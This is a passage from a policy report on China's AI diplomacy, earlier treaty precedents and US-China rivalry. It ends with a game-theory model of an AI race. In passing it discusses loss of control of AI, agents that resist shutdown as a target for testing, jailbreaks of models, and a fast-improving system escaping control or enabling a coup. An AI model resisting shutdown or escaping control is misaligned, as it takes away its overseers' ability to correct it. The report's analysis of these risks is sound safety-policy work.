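Many governments sent representatives to Shanghai but did not join WAICO. Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) reports official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations. Thailand's prime minister spoke at the opening ceremony, but Thailand is not a WAICO member. Asia Society noted that the founders included no major Western democracy. *Five Asean countries join China-led AI group* (Starr, 2026) points out that India also stayed out and belongs to the American-led Pax Silica. Kazakhstan belongs to both groups. Indonesia's coordinating minister for economic affairs, Airlangga Hartarto, said that WAICO was "not necessarily at odds" with Pax Silica.

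SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the 37 members are home to nearly half the world's population. Rounded population figures give about 40%, and China alone accounts for more than two-fifths of that. The members' limited technical capacity is a bigger problem for safety. In an index of AI capacity that Starr cites, Malaysia, Brazil and Russia are the only members besides China in the top 30. Most of the rest would struggle to verify a Chinese developer's claims about a model.

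Singapore ranks third in that index, so China would gain a lot from having it as a member. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI (2026), told parliament in September that the decision to join any initiative depends partly on the initiative's objectives and the areas of common interest. A country that has not yet answered an invitation can set conditions more easily than one that has already signed. Singapore could, for example, ask for a working group on testing as a condition of joining.

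### China's record at the United Nations

China has built support at the UN mainly by talking about development. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese-sponsored resolution that connected AI with sustainable development and national sovereignty. China and Zambia also co-chair a Group of Friends on AI capacity-building. Its eighty members are countries and UN entities, and it holds seminars and other events. Zambia later became a founding member of WAICO.

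In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies open to the whole world: a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The first Dialogue took place in Geneva in July 2026, ten days before the Shanghai conference. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first international AI forum to seat all 193 UN member states alongside companies, researchers and campaigners.

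During the preparations for Geneva, the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions over six months. Governments were the only group that ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. If developing countries express the same priorities to China in private, Beijing faces little pressure from them on safety. The ranking also suggests that China did not have to talk them into its agenda, since they would probably have asked for training and computers anyway.

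The scientific panel could give other countries better arguments. It has 40 members and two co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa. Its first report found that AI agents' capacity for software tasks was doubling roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lagged behind. An African or Asian minister could quote this in Beijing without seeming to take Washington's side. But the co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought that would politicise the evidence. A government would therefore have to turn the finding into a demand itself.

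At another UN summit in Geneva that week, the Chinese testing institute CAICT launched an initiative inviting organisations worldwide to pool their benchmarks and methods for evaluating large models. This could bring foreign tests to Chinese testers and spread Chinese tests abroad.

### Basu's case that Beijing is rewriting the norms

In *China's Pivot on Global AI* (2026), Arindrajit Basu, a researcher at Leiden University, argues that China mostly uses international AI bodies to change what other countries consider normal. He starts with the internet. In the 1990s, American diplomats promoted open flows of information, and few countries wanted to copy China's censorship system. Since then, internet shutdowns and content blocking have spread to democracies such as India and Indonesia, mainly for domestic reasons, which has made it easier for China to challenge the older liberal rules.

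China used to seek influence mostly by selling equipment, such as Huawei's networks and facial recognition systems. Basu thinks it now also wants to shape the rules. Exports give China material power, and UN resolutions make its state-centred approach look legitimate. Basu expected China to use WAICO to agree on positions with friendly governments and then bring them to the UN as a bloc. Training could also influence the rules. Michael Caster of the human rights group ARTICLE 19 argues in the CEIAS collection that organisations that train officials and set technical standards gradually shape what counts as international best practice.

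Shared wording gives some support to this view. Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* quotes a text on AI from a regional group that includes China, Russia and several Central Asian countries. The members agree to coordinate "development strategies, governance rules, and technical standards" while respecting national sovereignty. Xi used almost the same list in Shanghai in July. China is the most likely source of the phrase because it is by far the largest AI power in the group, but the similarity does not prove who wrote it.

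Basu also found clear limits to China's success. As of May 2026, developing countries had not explicitly endorsed its AI diplomacy or backed the institutions it proposed, even though some used Chinese AI products and attended its seminars. Basu thought they would keep working with China, the EU and the United States, and that many saw value in human rights safeguards as well as public order. The July signings make part of this out of date, since 36 other countries have now backed at least one Chinese institution. But most developing countries have not joined WAICO, and members' reasons for joining vary. An Indonesian deputy minister said it would help with "equitable technology transfer", while Russia's deputy prime minister hoped to promote Russian AI through it. Neither goal requires agreeing with Beijing on how states should govern AI.

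The emphasis on sovereignty is probably more of an obstacle to AI safety than the emphasis on development. A training course on AI can include a week on testing for loss of control. But if every state may govern AI as it likes, other countries have little basis for asking what happens inside a Chinese laboratory.

### Has the wish for standing changed what China says?

A safety clause added to a Chinese draft after other states objected would be strong evidence that they had influenced China. No drafts showing such a change seem to be public for the WAICO agreement or China's 2024 resolution. According to SESEC's summary, WAICO aims to promote "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy AI", which is close to a phrase in the title of an American-led UN resolution of March 2024. China may have taken the wording from that resolution, but that would be American influence, and the phrase does not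 commit anyone to testing.

There has been a clearer change in Xi's own language.

| Date | What Xi said about AI | What it could mean |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | AI should be safe, reliable and "controllable" | Political control, cybersecurity or reliance on domestic technology, as well as control of the AI itself |
| July 2026 | Warned of "loss of control" | Most likely, AI systems that behave in ways people did not intend |

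Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes in *Forum*, a collection of expert comments from Stanford University's DigiChina project, that Xi's speech contained his first known reference to loss of control specifically in AI. He also separated "inherent" risks from "secondary" ones, which might mean he is worried about flaws in the models themselves. Arcesati is not sure that Chinese leaders share the worries of the international AI safety community. The day before the speech, *Qiushi* had published an essay that seemed to focus more on preserving human judgement and power in general.

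Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group thinks China's wish for global leadership helps explain the change. While Chinese models were well behind, officials could treat the dangers of frontier AI as distant. Now that the models are close to the frontier, China needs to show foreign audiences that it takes their concerns seriously, especially in countries where it wants people to use its AI. As an example of these concerns, Lu cites the 2025 call by more than 200 prominent figures, including leading researchers and former heads of state, for the UN to set binding red lines.

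If Lu is right, other countries have some influence because they are an audience. But better models also give Beijing a domestic reason to worry, since a powerful Chinese system that escaped control would probably do its first damage in China. Either explanation could account for the speech and its timing. Lu's explanation would gain support if China adopted a safety measure that foreigners wanted but its own officials had no use for, such as publishing test results in English. In June 2025, the Carnegie Endowment proposed a similar check, which was to watch the next Shanghai conference for concrete commitments on frontier safety. A year after that conference, Xi's language had changed, but his pledges were about training, weather and cooperation centres rather than frontier safety.

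Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expects the speech to lead to more testing before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies may publish. That would be a real change in policy, and it might annoy the countries China is courting. In the CEIAS collection, Alicia García Herrero, chief economist for Asia Pacific at the bank Natixis, describes open-weight models as China's way of winning users in developing countries, where cost and access matter more than small differences in performance. Asia Society mentions reports that Beijing was considering export restrictions on its most advanced models.

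If Chinese regulators judged a new model too dangerous to publish and let only Chinese institutions use it, as MiniMax did with parts of M4, officials in Indonesia or Kenya might well see the same exclusion that Xi accuses the United States of. Xi promised open-source AI and warned against "new historical injustice", so holding back a model would lose China some of the goodwill it has just gained. Developing countries may therefore be pushing China to release more, whatever they say about safety in general.

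### What China signs and what it leaves alone

China signed the closing statement of the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025. The United States and Britain refused, and Britain complained that the text did too little about national security. A statement that Britain found too weak was easy for China to accept. CnAISDA also debuted at the summit, so China came away looking more interested in safety than the United States did. A year later, both China and the United States endorsed the Delhi summit's voluntary declaration.

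France launched the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. Its signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed it. China and the United States did not.

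Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Beijing does not seem to have committed to this timetable. It would find the proposal harder to dismiss than a French initiative, because its own 2025 action plan called the UN the "main channel" for AI governance. China would most likely welcome the framework warmly but raise sovereignty when the discussion turns to oversight.

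| Text | China's position | What it would require of AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| UN capacity-building resolution, 2024 | Sponsored it | No binding duty |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Signed | No binding duty |
| Delhi summit declaration, February 2026 | Endorsed | No binding duty |
| WAICO agreement, July 2026 | Founder and host | No known safety duty |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Did not sign | Outside testing "where appropriate"; alerts about serious incidents |
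| Guterres's proposal, November 2026 | No known commitment | Independent oversight, with details still open |

China has signed or sponsored the texts that require nothing definite of its laboratories. These are only a handful of cases, and China may have ignored the Paris Call because it was a small French project rather than because it called for testing. Still, a government that badly wanted a reputation for safety could have signed the Call without committing itself to much, since it sets no deadlines and the phrase "where appropriate" gives signatories wide discretion.

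Signing has taken China some diplomatic effort and, with WAICO, presumably some money. Staying out of the Paris Call has had no visible consequences for China. The United States also stayed out, and only six governments joined, so China's absence did not stand out. Guterres has not made his approval conditional on concessions from China either. He attended the WAICO signing in July and called the organisation a "natural development" of Xi's earlier initiative on AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

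### What WAICO's members could ask for

China would find it more awkward to refuse a safety request if it came from Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and South Africa. All four are founding members of WAICO, and their support makes it more than a group of China's closest partners. They could ask the Council for a working group on testing open-weight models before hospitals, tax offices and power companies use them. Singapore could attend as an observer and contribute the tests it has already run with other countries. Some of the 5,000 training places could go to people learning to run such tests in their own countries.

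China would have several reasons to agree. TC260's latest framework already names WAICO as a platform for cooperation on AI risks. Anyone can test a model whose weights are public, so the working group would not need to enter a Chinese laboratory. Blablová notes that studies have found some leading Chinese models easier to jailbreak, or trick into ignoring their safeguards, than comparable Western ones. She thinks WAICO could make AI safer if it encouraged more rigorous testing. China's own argument for sovereignty would also make it hard to object, because members would be deciding what to allow in their own public services.

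Nobody can recall published weights, so the members would have to ask for testing before release. They could ask Chinese companies to publish test results for loss of control and help with weapons on the day they release a model, and refuse to use models without those results in public services. To meet that deadline, a company would have to run the tests before release.

The working group could also serve China's purposes. If CAICT supplied most of its tests, the tests might count political criticism as a danger, and 37 countries would then be applying Chinese content rules in the name of safety. Basu fears something similar. Members could reduce the risk by limiting the group to physical and technical harms, such as cyberattacks, weapons and agents that resist shutdown. If China insisted on adding political content, members could leave the group and keep the tests. Brazil and Kenya are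 already drafting laws on AI providers, so they could add the same requirement to those laws without asking the Council.

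## What China did in earlier international agreements

In July 1996 China announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons, partly in response to "the appeal of the vast number of non-nuclear-weapon states". If WAICO's members asked China to test AI models before release, they would be asking for much less. Outsiders also had some success in influencing China on the ozone layer and, more doubtfully, on climate change. But China never joined the ban on landmines, it rejected an international ruling on the South China Sea, and it restricted Australian exports after Australia called for an inquiry into the origins of COVID-19.

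### The nuclear test ban

Governments negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in Geneva between January 1994 and August 1996. Countries without nuclear weapons wanted it to ban all nuclear explosions. *Ascending Order*, a book about rising powers and status, calls China the "biggest potential spoiler". The United States, Russia and Britain had already stopped testing, and after France's last test in January 1996, China was the only country still testing.

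China's neighbours also applied some pressure. Gill and Medeiros's *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies* describes how Japan suspended grants to China after a nuclear test in May 1995 and then froze them for the rest of the year. Some analysts believe that China cancelled a test that autumn partly to avoid losing more aid. But Japan left its low-interest loans in place, and these made up most of its official funding for China. Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan, which lie near the Chinese test site, formally protested about environmental damage. President Jiang Zemin replied that he understood their concerns but that there was no evidence of harm.

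China's most awkward demand in Geneva was an exception for "peaceful" nuclear explosions, which it said a populous country short of energy and minerals might need one day. Other delegations objected that a device for a peaceful explosion is essentially a bomb. Johnson (2009), who reported from the talks, describes what followed in detail in *Unfinished Business*. In February 1996 Iran suggested that members could approve such an explosion by a four-fifths vote. Several delegations liked the idea because they assumed nobody would get the votes. Campaigners then pointed out that weapons laboratories could use the clause to justify designing new devices, and Australia, Canada, Germany, Japan and Mexico led the opposition. China next tried to arrange an exception privately with the other four nuclear powers. When the news got out, campaigners and non-nuclear delegations organised against it again,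 and the Dutch chair, Jaap Ramaker, left the exception out of his draft treaty.

On 6 June China said it could accept a temporary ban on peaceful nuclear explosions. Canada offered to help with the wording, and the two countries agreed on a text that Ramaker put into his next draft. The treaty bans all nuclear explosions, but any member may ask a review conference to reconsider peaceful ones. Every country at that conference would have to agree, and then so would every member at a second conference to amend the treaty. An exception is therefore almost impossible, but China could still say that it had not given up the technology forever.

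This is good evidence that middle powers influenced at least the text. According to leaks that Johnson describes, the other nuclear powers were still discussing a periodic review of the ban with China. Without Canada and the other objectors, China might well have got more.

The best rival explanation is that China gave way once it had finished testing. It carried out six tests in the 25 months to July 1996, about twice its usual rate. In early June it announced that it would stop after one more test, and soon afterwards it dropped its main objections to the treaty. Gill and Medeiros think China's opening demands probably helped stall the talks and give the testers more time. China's warheads may also have been more advanced than Western analysts believed.

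China was stubborn on two other points, according to CISAC's *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, a summary from Stanford University's security studies centre. The first was preventing countries from abusing inspections. China wanted each inspection to need approval from two-thirds of the treaty's 51-member council, or 34 countries, according to the Centre for Aerospace Power and Strategic Studies (2026), an Indian think tank. The treaty requires 30. Second, China opposed letting countries combine their own satellite and intelligence data with data from the treaty's monitoring network to justify an inspection, because the United States and Russia had far more data of their own.

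The other point was that every country able to test must join before the treaty takes effect. India refused to sign, so the treaty is still not in force. The Strategist, an Australian policy site, blames China's stubbornness more than India. *China's Signature on Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, says China was the second country to sign, after the United States. Neither had ratified the treaty two decades later, according to ADST (2016), an American archive of diplomatic history. The Indian think tank reports that China has nevertheless kept to its moratorium since 1996.

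### Johnston's argument about image

Japan's frozen grants seem too small to explain why a government would limit its own nuclear arsenal. *Social States* (Johnston, 2007) offers another explanation. Alastair Iain Johnston, a political scientist at Harvard, studied China's conduct in security institutions between 1980 and 2000, looking for cases where it cooperated without a payment or a threat. *Challenging the Predominant Modes of Thought* (Olson, 2012), a review of the book, describes the three processes that Johnston thinks were at work. Officials may copy what others in an institution do, be persuaded that it is right, or go along with the group because they want its approval.

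The debate in Beijing over the test ban fits the third process best. People in the armed forces and the weapons laboratories argued that China was "not technically ready" to sign. The Foreign Ministry replied that China's standing as a responsible great power was at stake, and the leadership sided with the ministry. Gill and Medeiros add that officials justified the decision by appealing to China's national interest. They had decided that a good reputation was worth more to China than further tests, and do not seem to have been converted to the idea of arms control.

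Johnston relied on anonymous interviews with officials in China, the United States and Canada between 1996 and 2001. Olson points out that secrecy makes this kind of research difficult and that Chinese thinking may have changed since. In the early 1990s, China was trying to end the isolation that followed the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, and it needed foreign approval more than it does now.

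### The ozone treaty

Image also played a part in China's decision to protect the ozone layer, but in this case China asked for money in return, and other countries paid. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required its members to cut production of CFCs, the chemicals then used in refrigerators and spray cans. China and India refused to join. They used little of these chemicals at the time, but the treaty needed them. According to *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Pfluger, 2010), growing demand in China, India, Indonesia and Brazil could have doubled world CFC production from its 1986 level, even if all four had followed the treaty's looser rules for developing countries.

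The treaty also penalized countries that stayed out, by barring members from trading with them in CFCs or products containing CFCs. In *The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, Zhao and Ortolano used interviews with officials to reconstruct how Chinese ministries reacted. The Ministry of Light Industry wanted to join so that Chinese factories could keep exporting refrigerators. The Ministry of Chemical Industry feared for its new CFC plants, and the State Planning Commission thought China could not afford the substitutes. Tang Xiaoyan, a professor at Peking University, had been studying the problem since 1984, and her work helped persuade a senior official to send observers to the early talks. The ministries eventually agreed that China would join only if rich countries provided money and technology.

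China proposed an international fund in 1989. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that the United States opposed extra aid at a meeting in May 1990, and that both developing countries and U.S. allies urged President George H. W. Bush to change his mind. He did so within weeks, and delegates quoted in the Roanoke Times' *Delegates Praise U.S. Reversal of Ozone Policy* (1990) were relieved. Other countries may therefore have helped most by persuading the United States, which then helped pay for what China had requested.

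At the end of June 1990, governments meeting in London created a fund of up to $240 million over three years, with a quarter to come from the United States, according to the Los Angeles Times (1990). UNEP's *Report of the Second Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990), the official record, shows that some donors bargained openly. Britain promised at least $9 million, and $15 million if other major consumers joined. China's delegate said he would recommend that his government ratify the amended treaty, and it did so in June 1991.

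Zhao and Ortolano consider the fund the main incentive. It could instead have been the trade rule, which would have hurt China's refrigerator exports with or without a fund. The two are hard to separate because exporters had reason to switch chemicals even without the fund, while factories that sold only in China needed the money. Pfluger doubts that other treaties can also combine affordable payments with a credible trade threat.

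China missed the voluntary targets it had set itself for 1996, exceeding the production target by 94% and the consumption target by 65%. Most of its early rules were circulars with vague aims and no penalties, much like its current guidance on loss of control of AI. Beijing then brought in local environmental bureaus to inspect factories, and by the end of 1999 it had met the treaty's first limits. The environment agency had its own reasons to make this work, since managing the fund's projects gave it staff, training and more influence over stronger ministries.

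### Climate talks from Copenhagen to Paris

At the Copenhagen summit in 2009, small island states asked for a binding agreement and a 1.5°C limit on global warming, and the EU wanted the world to halve its emissions by 2050. China resisted all of these proposals. It had already promised to cut its emissions per unit of GDP by 40–45% between 2005 and 2020, but it would not accept an international cap. President Barack Obama settled the final text with the leaders of China, India, Brazil and South Africa, without the EU present. Rich countries also promised to raise $100 billion a year for developing countries by 2020, though China was not the main intended recipient.

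The Europeans did better in Durban two years later. They offered to extend their commitments under the Kyoto Protocol, which bound only developed countries, if everyone else agreed to negotiate a new agreement covering all countries. The island states and the poorest countries supported them. China could no longer claim to speak for the whole developing world, and it accepted the offer. The United States had long wanted China to have obligations too, so the middle powers and Washington were again pushing in a similar direction.

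In November 2014 Xi Jinping and Obama announced their climate targets together, and China said its emissions would peak around 2030. At the Paris summit in December 2015, the Marshall Islands led a "high ambition coalition" with the EU and dozens of developing countries. The United States joined the coalition, but China did not. In the final agreement, China accepted that countries would pursue efforts to limit warming to 1.5°C and submit new targets every five years.

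The coalition probably deserves some credit for the 1.5°C goal and the five-year cycle. It is much less likely to have changed China's target, which China had announced a year earlier alongside President Obama. China had domestic reasons to act, since smog had become a political problem in its cities and it was building the world's largest solar industry. The Paris Agreement was also fairly easy to sign because it let each government choose its own target and set no penalty for missing it.

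### Three refusals

Canada moved negotiations on a landmine ban out of the usual disarmament talks, where China could have blocked it. Governments that wanted a complete ban negotiated a treaty among themselves and opened it for signature in Ottawa in December 1997. They had no way to pay China to join or penalise it for staying out. China, which has very long land borders, did not join, saying it needed mines for defence. It did accept tighter limits on their use under an older weapons convention.

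Olson lists China's refusal to sign the Ottawa landmine treaty among the cases that may count against Johnston's theory, since a government that cared about its image should have wanted to sign a popular humanitarian treaty. One possible answer is that the United States, Russia and India also stayed out, so China was not isolated as it had been over nuclear tests. China may also have refused because it wanted to keep its mines.

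The Philippines took China to arbitration in 2013 over China's claims in the South China Sea. In July 2016 the tribunal ruled that China had no legal basis for claiming historic rights to resources across most of that sea. China boycotted the hearings and declared the ruling void. The United States urged both sides to respect the decision, though it has never joined the law of the sea convention that the tribunal was set up under.

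Even so, China changed its conduct a little. The tribunal had found that China unlawfully kept Filipino fishermen away from Scarborough Shoal, and a few months after the ruling China let them return. By then the new Philippine president, Rodrigo Duterte, had put the ruling aside and visited Beijing, so this looks more like a reward to him than respect for the tribunal. The change did not last, and in 2023 Chinese vessels laid a floating barrier at the shoal.

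In April 2020 Australia called for an independent inquiry into the origins of COVID-19. China's ambassador suggested that Chinese consumers might stop buying Australian wine and beef. Over the following months China imposed tariffs of about 80% on Australian barley and up to 218% on wine, and restricted imports of coal, beef, timber and lobster. It kept buying Australian iron ore, which it could not easily replace. Australia had also angered Beijing by banning Huawei from its 5G network in 2018, so the inquiry was probably not the only reason for the restrictions.

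In May 2020, in the same week as the barley tariff, China supported a World Health Assembly resolution for an impartial evaluation of the international response to the pandemic. The EU drafted the resolution, more than 130 countries sponsored it, and it did not single out China. Scientists visited Wuhan in early 2021, but China withheld data on early cases and rejected the plan for a second phase. The broader coalition got China's consent without being punished, but it did not get the answers Australia had wanted.

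### What the successes had in common

| Case | Offer or threat | Strategic cost to China | Position of the US | How isolated China was | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test ban | Japan froze grants | High, but lower after its final tests | Supported the ban | The only country still testing | Stopped testing and signed |
| Ozone | Money, technology and trade limits | Very low | Opposed the fund, then paid a quarter | India also held out | Joined and eventually complied |
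| Climate | Pressure, with some aid for poorer countries | Low in military terms, high for industry | Made a joint announcement with China | Poorer countries wanted more from it | Accepted reviews and chose its own target |
| Landmines | None | Moderate | Refused to join | Several large powers also refused | Stayed out |
| South China Sea | A ruling nobody could enforce | Very high | Supported the ruling | Few governments pressed it hard | Rejected the ruling |
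| COVID-19 inquiry | None | Low in military terms, high for the leadership | Blamed China and supported an inquiry | Australia was exposed; the EU had wide support | Punished Australia, backed a milder text |

The United States took part in all three successes, at least by the end. US involvement was not enough by itself, because Washington also supported the South China Sea ruling and an inquiry into COVID-19. Payment mattered a great deal in the ozone agreement but very little in the nuclear test ban. Pressure from developing countries seems to have helped with the test ban and in Durban, where China risked losing its claim to represent them.

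China could also present each concession as its own choice. In the nuclear test ban talks, Canada offered a clause on peaceful explosions that China will probably never use, and the Paris Agreement let China set its own climate target. The tribunal in the South China Sea case could not offer China a similar option because it had to rule on whether China's claims were lawful.

Six cases cannot prove much. They are well known because each ended in a clear success or a clear failure, and the even split is a result of that selection. With so few cases and at least four possible conditions, several explanations fit equally well. One is that China was weaker in the 1990s, since the two clearest successes date from 1991 and 1996 and the two angriest refusals came after 2015. The cases are also hard to compare because a treaty, a court ruling and a call for an inquiry ask for very different things.

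### How frontier AI compares

AI is closest to the nuclear case in military value. But China's weapons scientists could finish a series of tests and then tell the leadership that the arsenal was good enough. AI developers have no such stopping point, and a halt today would leave China behind the United States in a technology that is still improving quickly. Judging by these cases, China would be very unlikely to accept a halt that only middle powers demanded. A duty to test models for loss of control would burden China much less and is closer to the ozone rules.

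Payment could also help with a testing duty. Foreign governments could afford to pay for testers, computing time and training, and a Chinese agency that managed the money might defend the tests as the environment agency defended the ozone programme. Paying China to give up more capable models would be harder. Factories could replace CFCs with other chemicals, but a developer cannot buy a safe substitute for a more capable model. Foreign governments also could not compensate China for giving up investment on the scale of Alibaba's $53 billion plan, which alone is over 200 times the ozone fund's budget for its first three years, before adjusting for inflation.

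AI's biggest disadvantage compared with the successful cases is that compliance is harder to verify. Nuclear explosions shake the ground, and when North Korea tested a small device in 2006, 20 stations detected it even though the test ban's monitoring network was only 60% complete, according to a comment printed in Johnson's book. CFCs can be detected in the air, and in 2019 scientists used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of an unexplained rise in one banned chemical to eastern China. Emissions fell after the Chinese authorities cracked down. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they cannot show whether it is training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions.

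Outsiders can check open-weight models much as the scientists checked the air, but they would need inspections to check private models. The MIRI draft uses nuclear inspections as a precedent, but China fought over how many votes should be needed to approve one, even when the evidence was a tremor that anyone could measure. It would presumably resist more strongly if the evidence were an American intelligence report about a laboratory in Hangzhou.

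After an accident with a Chinese model, a single government that publicly demanded an investigation could expect China to retaliate, as it did against Australia. It would be safer for a hundred countries to jointly request a review of how everyone had handled the incident.

China might accept an agreement on testing modeled on the Paris Agreement. Each government would publish its own rules for testing frontier models, report on them every year or two, and explain any gaps to the others. The reports would need to be that frequent because AI changes too fast for Paris's five-year cycle. The agreement would be weak at first, as Paris was, but it would give countries such as Brazil and Singapore a regular chance to ask why China's rules left out loss of control.

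A superintelligence ban signed only by middle powers would probably look more like the landmine treaty. It might stigmatise the technology and bind the countries that joined, none of which is close to building it. With the United States also outside the treaty, China would have little reason to feel embarrassed about staying out.

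## How US competition affects China's willingness to cooperate

The United States took part, at least by the end, in each of the earlier agreements that China accepted. It is also China's main rival in AI, and analysts disagree about how that rivalry affects Beijing's willingness to cooperate. Some think that American talk of winning a race, combined with chip controls, makes Chinese leaders see safety proposals as a way to hold China back. Others think Beijing will negotiate seriously only if the United States is clearly ahead. This matters to countries like the Netherlands, which enforces chip controls under American pressure. If the first group is right, those controls make it harder for the Dutch to persuade Beijing of anything, but if the second is right, they help get Beijing to negotiate.

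### Why rivalry might make Beijing distrustful

In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AI that matches human ability across most tasks. Donald Trump has since written, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that such talk could itself start a race to superintelligence. The paper finds little public sign that China is trying to get there first, but argues that China may feel compelled to try if it thinks the United States is doing so. It quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that the story of a Chinese bid for superintelligence came "almost entirely" from people and organisations associated with the United States.

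Some Chinese companies now sound more like their American rivals. Alibaba has a roadmap to superintelligence, and Zhipu wants its next model to train itself. But these ambitions are weak evidence of a national programme, and the Chinese government has put a lot of its effort into spreading AI through the economy.

Chinese officials object most strongly when an American proposes safety and containment together. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in AI development. He wrote that pacing AI worldwide "will require cooperation with China", but also that the United States should slow China's progress and keep its chip restrictions. For China, this plan would have meant slowing down while it was behind. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that China's Foreign Ministry said "fearmongering, confrontation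 and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, and that the state-run *Global Times* called Amodei's remarks "packed with containment provisions targeting China".

Other Chinese figures have been more conciliatory. Fu Ying, who presented CnAISDA to foreigners in Paris in February 2025, said there that worsening US-China relations were harming efforts to manage AI's risks. Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, spoke at a defence conference in Beijing the day after the Foreign Ministry's attack on Amodei. He said there was "a growing need" for cooperation on AI and that the two governments should build up their dialogue.

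Chinese officials have also come to treat chip controls as an AI safety issue. TC260 lists foreign export controls among the risks in its latest framework, and the *Qiushi* essay criticises them. When American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the dangers of AI, the Chinese delegation protested against American restrictions. Beijing wants the chips, so it has a reason to claim that the controls damage cooperation, but the complaint could still be sincere. A Chinese scientist who recommends an American safety test has to convince officials who think American AI policy is designed to keep China weak.

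### Why strength might bring Beijing to the table

In "Situational Awareness", an American essay that Chinese readers have discussed, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the United States should compete hard and build a comfortable lead. It could then give up part of that lead to spend more time on safety, and negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. A Chinese government that expected to lose the race would have good reason to prefer a deal.

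Rendall and colleagues doubt several steps of this plan. Aschenbrenner seemed to assume that China would not attack while the United States was pulling ahead, and that the United States could then either intimidate the Chinese government or overthrow it without unacceptable losses. He also assumed that a victorious United States would still want a safety regime. The Trump administration says it seeks "global AI dominance", but Rendall and colleagues think it has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would do what people want.

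Chinese statements about nuclear weapons suggest that American strength makes China less willing to negotiate, though officials would have little reason to admit the opposite, because that would weaken their position. In 2020 the first Trump administration wanted China to join arms talks with Russia. Fu Cong, then the Foreign Ministry's head of arms control, replied that China would gladly take part if the United States first came down to China's level. The American arsenal was many times larger, so this was in effect a refusal. One reason to refuse is that a country that accepts a limit while it is behind may stay behind for good.

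Chinese strategists have a related idea, "asymmetric strategic stability". *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes it as depending on each power remaining vulnerable to the other. A smaller arsenal is enough as long as the stronger country cannot escape retaliation. An American lead in AI large enough to let the United States dictate terms might also end its vulnerability to retaliation, so Chinese planners would probably see such a lead as an emergency.

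China's past behaviour also gives the strength argument only limited support. China became more cooperative as its own technology improved. It dropped its resistance to the nuclear test ban as it finished its own tests, and Xi began to warn of losing control of AI as Chinese models neared the frontier. American strength may have contributed by giving China something to fear, but a widening American lead does not seem to have made Beijing more willing to cooperate.

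### The trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman argue that if the people who want to race to superintelligence are right about it, racing is a terrible idea, even for the likely winner. Their argument assumes that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care above all about their own survival.

The first danger is war, because a rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack before the project was complete. Secrecy would not remove the danger, because China would have more reason to attack if its spies couldn't steal the American research. If they could steal it, China would keep up and the United States would gain little.

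The second danger is loss of control. Slow improvement in AI would give rivals time to catch up or intervene, so a country would probably need its AI to improve very suddenly to gain a decisive advantage. But developers would find a system hardest to control when it was improving that quickly. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge of the system could become powerful enough to overthrow their own government.

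Katzke and Futerman therefore think each country would prefer a world where nobody builds superintelligence to one where it builds superintelligence alone. This makes the situation a trust dilemma, in which a country does better by racing only if it expects its rival to race. If it were a prisoner's dilemma, a country would do better by racing no matter what its rival did.

The table gives an example with made-up numbers for how much each country values each outcome. The numbers are the same for both countries.

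| | The rival restrains | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The country restrains | 4 | 0 |
| The country races | 3 | 2 |

Let $t$ be the chance, in Beijing's view, that Washington will restrain itself. Restraint is worth $4t$ to Beijing on average, because it gets 4 if Washington also restrains and nothing if Washington races. Racing is worth $3t + 2(1-t)$, or $2 + t$. Beijing should therefore restrain itself when

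$$4t > 2 + t, \quad \text{which means} \quad t > \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

If Beijing is only 60% sure that Washington will hold back, it races, even though it would much prefer that neither country did. Washington faces the same payoffs and may have the same doubts, in which case both governments would race and confirm each other's suspicions.

Katzke and Futerman use more optimistic numbers: 10 if both restrain, 2 for racing alone, 1 if both race and 0 for restraining alone. (Their table gives the 2 to the country that restrains alone, but their argument works only if the country that races alone gets it.) With these numbers, restraint is the better choice for each government if it sees just over an 11% chance that the other will restrain too. They think a race is dangerous enough to justify so wide a gap between the good and bad outcomes, so even imperfect checks on compliance would be enough.

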